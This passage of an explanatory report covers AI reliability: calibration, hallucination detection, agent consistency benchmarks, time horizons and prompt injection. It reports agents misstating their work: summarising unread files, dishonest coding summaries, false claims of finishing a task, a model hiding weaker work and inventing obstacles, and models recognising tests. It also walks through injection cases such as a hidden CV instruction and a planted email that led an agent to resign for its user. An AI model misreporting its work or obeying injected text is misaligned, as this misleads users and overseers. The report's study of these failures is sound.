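People lowered their estimates slightly after the test and came closer to the truth. ChatGPT started with an equally good estimate but then raised it by almost three sketches. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 but estimated afterwards that it had recognised more than 14.

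The other studies make the contrast less clear. People lowered their estimates after every test, but this didn't always make them more accurate. In the first trivia test, they expected to get 11.2 of 22 questions right and got 11.5. Afterwards they estimated 9.7, which is less than the 11 they could expect from guessing, since each question had two options. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did make more accurate estimates after the test in both studies that included it.

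Across all five studies, the models' estimates of their own scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. Discrimination was fairly good on the sketches, at 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, but poor for both people and models on football results and trivia. In the first trivia test, people scored 0.50, which is chance, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.65.

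Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task. Someone who struggles to name a sketch remembers the struggle and takes it into account, while a model may have no equivalent signal. This explanation is speculative, and the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025. The results also don't show whether Margondai and colleagues are right about experts, because people answering obscure trivia have little relevant expertise.

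### Looking for doubt inside the model

Post-training can damage a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but matched much less well after post-training, which included feedback from human raters. Raters may prefer answers that sound sure, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing.

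The internal probability is also hard to use outside multiple-choice tests. A model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so the probability of one answer is split among three phrasings. A low probability might mean that the model is unsure of the fact, or only that the fact can be phrased in many ways.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

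1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Use a language model to group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.50. If the answers divide by meaning into groups of four, three, two and one, it is 1.28, and the model is probably making something up. The method needs no answer key, so it can work on questions nobody has asked before.

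Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the training text contains a popular myth, every sampled answer may repeat it, in which case the entropy will be zero. The method also requires many model calls for each question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues reduced the computation by training a small classifier to estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer.

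The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested applies the same idea with less computation, but it still missed many wrong answers. Disagreement between answers is a useful sign that the model made something up, but answers that agree can still be wrong.

### False accounts of the model's own work

A model can also be wrong about what it has done. If a contract fails to upload, the model may still summarize it, based on the file's name and what contracts usually contain. The user then has false information about the contract and the impression that the model read it.

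Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay written by Claude, describes several ways this can happen. A scanned document may contain no readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or the software may cut off a long file partway through. Often the software passes on the empty or incomplete file without an error message. In tests where OpenAI had removed the images, its o3 model still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

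Some of these failures can be caught without improving the model's self-knowledge. The software around the model can count the pages the model received and show the user that number, as Hetzscholdt's essay recommends. A scan that arrives intact but is too blurred to read is harder to catch, because the model itself has to recognise that it can't read the page.

Agents can give false accounts of their work on longer tasks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports figures from the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's own safety and capability report on the two models. In a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. If Fable 5's rate were the same in ordinary use, a programmer who read 20 of its summaries a day would see about one dishonest one. The real rate could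 well be lower, since developers often design such tests to provoke the behaviour.

Newer models don't always do so well. Hetzscholdt's essay cites an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some research tasks without disclosing it and had sometimes invented obstacles.

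A good test result also gives only limited reassurance. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI based this caution partly on evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested.

Models can also misjudge their work even when they describe it honestly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry projects. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated the originality of minor variations on existing work. No report from the exercises so far has scored above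 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

This kind of error is harder to measure than a wrong answer on a quiz. There is no answer key for whether an idea is new, so a specialist has to search the literature and judge. If a model calls every idea promising, the specialist has to check every one.

### The cost of a silent error

An organisation can send a model's error to a person only if something marks the case as doubtful. Suppose an insurer's model processes 10,000 claims a month and gets 5% of them wrong, and the staff have time to check 1,000. They check the claims where the model's confidence is lowest and correct every error they see.

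| Errors among the 1,000 claims checked | Errors left | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 500 (chance) | 450 | 95.5% |
| 300 of 500 | 200 | 98% |
| 450 of 500 | 50 | 99.5% |

The model's accuracy and the staff's workload are the same in every row. With good discrimination, the insurer removes 90% of the errors, which adds one nine of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat this ability to anticipate failure, which they call predictability, as a separate part of an agent's reliability.

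People show doubt even when nobody asks them to rate their confidence. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Oppenheimer points out that listeners notice a furrowed brow or a slow answer. A chatbot gives fewer of these cues, and it can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

The insurer's problem gets worse when the model falsely reports that it completed a task. If it reports that it checked a claim against the customer's policy when the policy never loaded, that claim looks safer than one where it reported the failure. Staff will then spend their time on other claims, and may learn of the error only when the customer complains.

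## Why do AI agents fail at tasks they are able to do?

AI agents fail at tasks they are able to do because each attempt can go differently and a long task gives them many chances to go wrong. They also tend to build on an early mistake instead of fixing it. On a test of office data analysis, the most consistent agent gets 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, while another gets 91.3% right on at least one.

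### Succeeding every time

The software company Sierra built one of the first tests to measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In it, agents handle customer service for an imaginary shop and airline. A language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use software tools to change its records. A program then compares the records with the only correct outcome.

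Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep the one that works. An agent that handles refunds for a shop needs a high pass^k, because the shop can't issue the same refund several times and keep the best result.

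If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. Of the ten possible sets of three runs, four contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

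Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores for five attempts, depending on where their failures fall.

| Average success rate | All five succeed, if failures are random | All five succeed, if the same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of the tasks. If its failures had been purely random, that 25% would have been 2%, so there must have been some tasks it could nearly always do and others it nearly always failed.

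### What current agents get right five times out of five

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced a test of 80 questions of the kind a business or data analyst might face, such as finding a figure in several years of health spending reports. The agent can run code, open web pages and view images. It attempts each question five times, and the main score, pass^5, counts only the questions it answers correctly all five times.

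When Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* launched in August 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 5 with 54%. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 62.5%, having answered 50 of the 80 questions correctly on all five attempts. No model averages more than 71.3% on single attempts. If Astra averaged that much and failed at random, it would get only 18% of the questions right all five times. Most of its failures must therefore fall on the same questions each time.

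Other models are much less consistent. Inkling 2 Mini averages 71.0%. It answers 91.3% of the questions correctly at least once but at most 61.3% correctly every time, so its results are mixed on at least 30% of them. Two models from the launch show that average scores hide this difference in consistency.

| | Average attempt | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

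Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 81% of the questions right at least once, but that includes 40% that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A manager who has seen it answer one of those questions correctly can't assume it will do so again. Artificial Analysis points out that someone still has to check answers that are only sometimes right, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

The company also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model settled on a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck with it to the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not check its work in 39% of its failures, and xAI's Grok 4.5 favored its own assumptions over the documents' contents in 54% of its failures.

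Results are similar for agents that change live records. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in simulated software products and gives no credit for partly correct changes. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, completed 87.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 58.8% in all three. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%.

Part of the variation comes from models choosing words at random. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse data 480 times, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting. The results varied considerably even between runs of the same combination. They note that human analysts given the same data and question also reach different results.

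Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness wherever the software allowed it, but their agents still behaved differently from run to run. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. If that word leads the agent to open a different file, everything it does afterwards may change.

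### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They derived four dimensions of reliability from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their equipment, and they measure these dimensions in twelve ways.

| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
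| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, based on the agent's stated confidence after each task |
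| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

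Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had another model reword the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken any rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where an agent has a limited set of tools, and barely on GAIA, where it can go anywhere on the web.

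Progress was also uneven across the dimensions. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, and recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations still involved money, such as refunding the wrong amount. Agents also coped well with broken tools, usually by trying again or finding another route. A harmless rewording of the request disrupted some agents more than a technical fault did.

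Consistency improved little. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem, so its runs can differ more.

### How strong is the Princeton evidence?

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores behind these findings. On both tests combined, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The two scales are hard to compare because some parts of the reliability score are high for every agent. No agent scores below 0.84 for robustness, so going from 0.84 to a perfect score would add only about 0.05 to the overall average. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, so it has much more room to improve.

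An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so an agent's score will often fall as its accuracy rises from very low to middling. A flat trend in consistency can therefore hide real progress. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time and scores 0.80 for consistency, while one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.55.

Agents do get different results when they repeat the same task. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists an agent with 74.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of only 0.64. A task run five times scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. To average 0.64, the agent must have had mixed results on between 38% and 56% of the tasks.

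An outside review of an earlier version, posted on PREreview, praised the study but questioned several choices. Equal weights may not suit a bank, which would care far more about a broken rule than about varying costs. Two general tests can't represent medicine or law, and both the confidence scores and the safety judgements come from language models that may be unreliable. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They add that they tried only one agent program per test, and that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

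The researchers also corrected errors in their own work before publishing the final version. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, which made agents look worse than they were. An audit of the GAIA setup then found that agents could reach the official answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that had copied them. A fault in the setup also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

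The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton reports that all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, whose results on AA-AnalystAgent suggest that consistency may have improved since. That test uses different tasks, so it can't confirm that improvement.

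### Random errors and systematic errors

Running an agent several times and combining the answers removes many random errors, but not systematic ones, which are the same each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is random and how much is systematic. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme.

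They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100. Both have an average squared error of 100. Averaging many answers would remove the second model's error but not the first's.

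The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have caused this pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had a larger random share, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

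Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or grew with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

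Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. This is much harder to do with an agent that acts in the world, because it can't repeat actions such as making a payment or deleting a file to average the results.

The paper drew strong criticism, mostly for its wider conclusion that future AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, made this criticism. One commenter objected that the researchers' measure of "incoherence" has little to do with incoherent thinking, since a model that makes very few errors can still get a high incoherence score if those errors are random. Members of the research team agreed with some of the points and revised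 their blog post to clarify that they had measured only the share of a model's error that is random.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a question, whereas a long one could support any of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

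Whatever the cause of the correlation, if an agent takes unusually long over a task, it is worth running the task again to see whether the answer changes. But the models in this experiment date from 2025, and other tests show that many failures are not random. The evaluation organisation METR has run many agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of these sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

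### How errors add up

An agent can fail a long task even when every step is easy. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

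Each added nine of reliability per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent handle a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That improvement would be almost impossible to notice in a single step, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, based a well-known argument against language models on this arithmetic. A model writes one piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. However small *e* is, this probability shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

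The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then cause lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Whether errors compound in practice depends on how well agents recover from them.

### Time horizons and half-lives

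Real tasks rarely have a known number of steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives agents tasks of many lengths, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and fits a curve to their success rates. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. In early 2025, METR reported that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

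The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by a person's working time. This simple rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. It implies that an agent has a half-life. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

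If *T* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is:

*T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

This table applies the formula to an agent that completes half of all tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | About 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 73 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 7 minutes |
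| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 42 seconds |

If the rule is right, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a day will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person seven minutes or less. This would explain how the same agent can complete an impressive project and fail at a modest one, since even the shorter task leaves plenty of chances to fail.

METR's measurements suggest that the real drop is somewhat steeper at first. The best model in Ord's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a third. Zhao fitted curves to a later release of METR's data. For nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimated 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of at most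 two hours.

Requiring repeated success also shortens the time horizon. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's runs, by Merlet Echavarría, which found that for agents to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row, tasks had to be about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for a 50% chance of succeeding once. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and had a constant failure rate, they would have to be four times shorter. The smaller factor is more evidence that an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks.

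None of these horizons applies to work in general. METR's tasks can be graded automatically and don't require working with other agents. An agent might have a horizon of many hours for programming and a very short one for tasks that depend on judging space or movement.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Ord thought a constant failure rate would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on METR's tasks. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at finding and fixing their mistakes, but the results also combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so the results for long tasks mostly reflect the stronger ones.

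In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Newer analyses had used a curve with an extra number, *κ*, that describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls if *κ* is lower. Estimates of *κ* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. If the risk falls, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks but worse on short ones, where users most want high reliability.

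Zhao shows that these curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. When a tester combines the results, 29% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 9% of the attempts still running after eight hours fail in the ninth. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the attempts at tasks with the one-hour half-life have failed by then.

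Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises, failure is more likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so two short successes are more likely than one long one, and if the risk falls, they are less likely.

Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the typical leading model, two successes at a one-hour task were about as likely as one success at a task of 1.3 to 1.4 hours, which suggests rising risk. This result was strongest for five models in METR's older data. It disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

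Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The agent might do worse as a task goes on, or tasks that take people longer might be harder for an agent, minute for minute. Zhao points out that researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

### Can agents notice and repair their mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues came closer to such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to keep carrying out simple steps. In each step, the model looked up numbers in a list and added them to a running total. Many models that were almost perfect at a single step became less accurate as the task went on.

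The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers put errors into the record of earlier steps, models became more likely to make new ones. A language model is trained to continue text in the style of what came before, so the most natural continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect. This is worse than the situation LeCun's formula describes, because each error makes the next one more likely.

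However, models that reasoned before each answer were largely immune and could carry out far more steps. Reasoning let them work out each step afresh instead of following the pattern of earlier answers. The most damaging form of compounding therefore seems to depend on how developers train and run the model, and not to be built into every system that predicts text.

Whether an agent recovers also seems to depend on what went wrong. Agents in the Princeton study recovered well when a tool failed, but in that case an agent can see from the error message that something is wrong. An agent that misreads a column heading gets no such message, and if it checks its total against the same wrong column, it will conclude that the total is right. This may be why so many of the failures on AA-AnalystAgent began with a wrong assumption that the model never revisited.

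LeCun's argument does not hold in general, because agents repair some of their errors and now complete tasks far longer than would seem possible if it did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's maintainers certified in November 2026 is an extreme example. A program checked every line, so no faulty line could remain and invalidate the rest. The argument still applies to tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake until the end.

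### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects, where mistakes can accumulate for hours before a client sees the result. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from work that freelancers had already completed, including architectural designs, animations and computer games. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and count the project as a success if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

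When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 now succeeds on 41.3%. That is very fast progress, but a client who gave Fable 5.2 one of these projects would still probably get unacceptable work.

The score combines failures from lack of ability with failures from unreliability. Fable 5.2 may be unable to do some of the failed projects, and might complete others on a second attempt. A pass^k score would help separate the two kinds of failure. The index also doesn't measure how often humans fail, because it includes only projects that a freelancer finished. To measure that, the organisers would have to give the same projects to new freelancers and count how many missed the deadline, misread the brief or delivered something the client would reject.

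## What other flaws do experts call unsolved?

Besides hallucination, misplaced confidence and inconsistency, experts point to several flaws that nobody has fully fixed. Models may fail on inputs unlike their training examples, obey instructions hidden in a web page, lose track of a long conversation, agree with a user who is wrong, or repeat a mistake that someone corrected last week. In tests, the best models of 2026 handle unfamiliar inputs and hidden instructions far better than earlier ones did. There is less evidence of progress on the other three.

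### The list in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues include a table of documented reliability failures in the *International AI Safety Report*. It has five categories.

| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Citing court cases that don't exist, giving outdated information |
| Basic reasoning | Getting calculations wrong, missing simple causes and effects |
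| Unfamiliar inputs | Misclassifying an image when the lighting or background changes |
| Tool use | Sending a user's private picture to an outside tool, losing track of recent information |
| Several agents working together | Mismanaging a shared resource because each agent pursues its own interest |

More than 30 people wrote the report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave feedback on a later one, along with senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The examples in the table come from papers published between 2021 and 2025. They show that each kind of failure has happened, but not how often or whether current models still fail in these ways. Some of the reference numbers are also wrong. For example, the one for failed calculations leads to an article about Air Canada's chatbot.

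The evidence is thinnest for failures in groups of agents. Bengio and colleagues note that few have been documented in systems people actually use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues warned the US government's centre for AI standards that one agent's mistake can become another's starting point (*Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026).

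### Flaws that have largely gone

The entry on calculations is out of date. Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 correctly answered only 59% of three-digit multiplications, such as 437 × 862. A model that answers at once has to write the first digit of the product before working out the rest. Newer models write out the intermediate steps first, and many can also run a short program to do the calculation. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It couldn't have scored that high if it often made mistakes in simple arithmetic.

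Counting the letters in a word, another famous weakness, became much easier for models once they could spell the word out before answering.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled with other simple tasks: counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Training rewards whatever works on the training examples, including shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Going to that spot and going to the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the rewards didn't teach the agent to follow the coin.

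ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model copes with something new. It has 135 small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

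Language models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own software for managing long sessions.

In the standard set-up, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each amount of reasoning.

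| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its earlier work preserved than on the highest setting without it. This suggests that the standard score mostly reflects trouble retaining what Astra had learned rather than trouble learning it.

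OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might one day look back on this model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason like a person. Critics objected that Astra's 99.9% score depended on software that rival developers can't use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, had compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different set-up. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

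Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accused OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. Live Science reports that a draft of the announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results list both scores, under different reasoning settings. Choosing the higher one made little difference here, since Astra scored above 96% at every setting.

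ARC Prize sees the standard set-up as a way to compare models on equal terms, and the other as a way to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. It thinks a true AGI should be able to solve the games under standard conditions, and it does not call Astra an AGI. The higher score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra if the product they buy includes the same software. People playing the games could also remember what they had just tried.

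With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison, if anything, favours people.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can't handle anything new. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business tasks across several applications. Harmless rewording also disrupted some agents in the Princeton study, and in March 2026 Rabanser and colleagues wrote that no agent came close to their 99.9% threshold for unsupervised work in critical areas.

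### Text mistaken for instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model will read. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to approve it for interview. If the model follows the instruction, the applicant has taken control of the recruiter's software without having access to it.

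This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He compares the attack with an older one on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats them as commands.

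A language model has no such channel. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV into one long text, and the model predicts what should come next. Developers can mark which part is the CV and train the model to ignore orders inside it. But this training creates a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so an attacker may find wording that overcomes it. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because attackers can rephrase an order in endless ways.

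David C concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as the database attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company planted an email telling its browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

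OpenAI found this attack using another model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to invent attacks, test them in a simulator and improve them. OpenAI then trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that work.

### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked for 21 of the 41 kinds of harmful behaviour tested and on models from several companies.

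Some newer models are considerably harder to hijack. This table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a test by the security company Gray Swan. The figures come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
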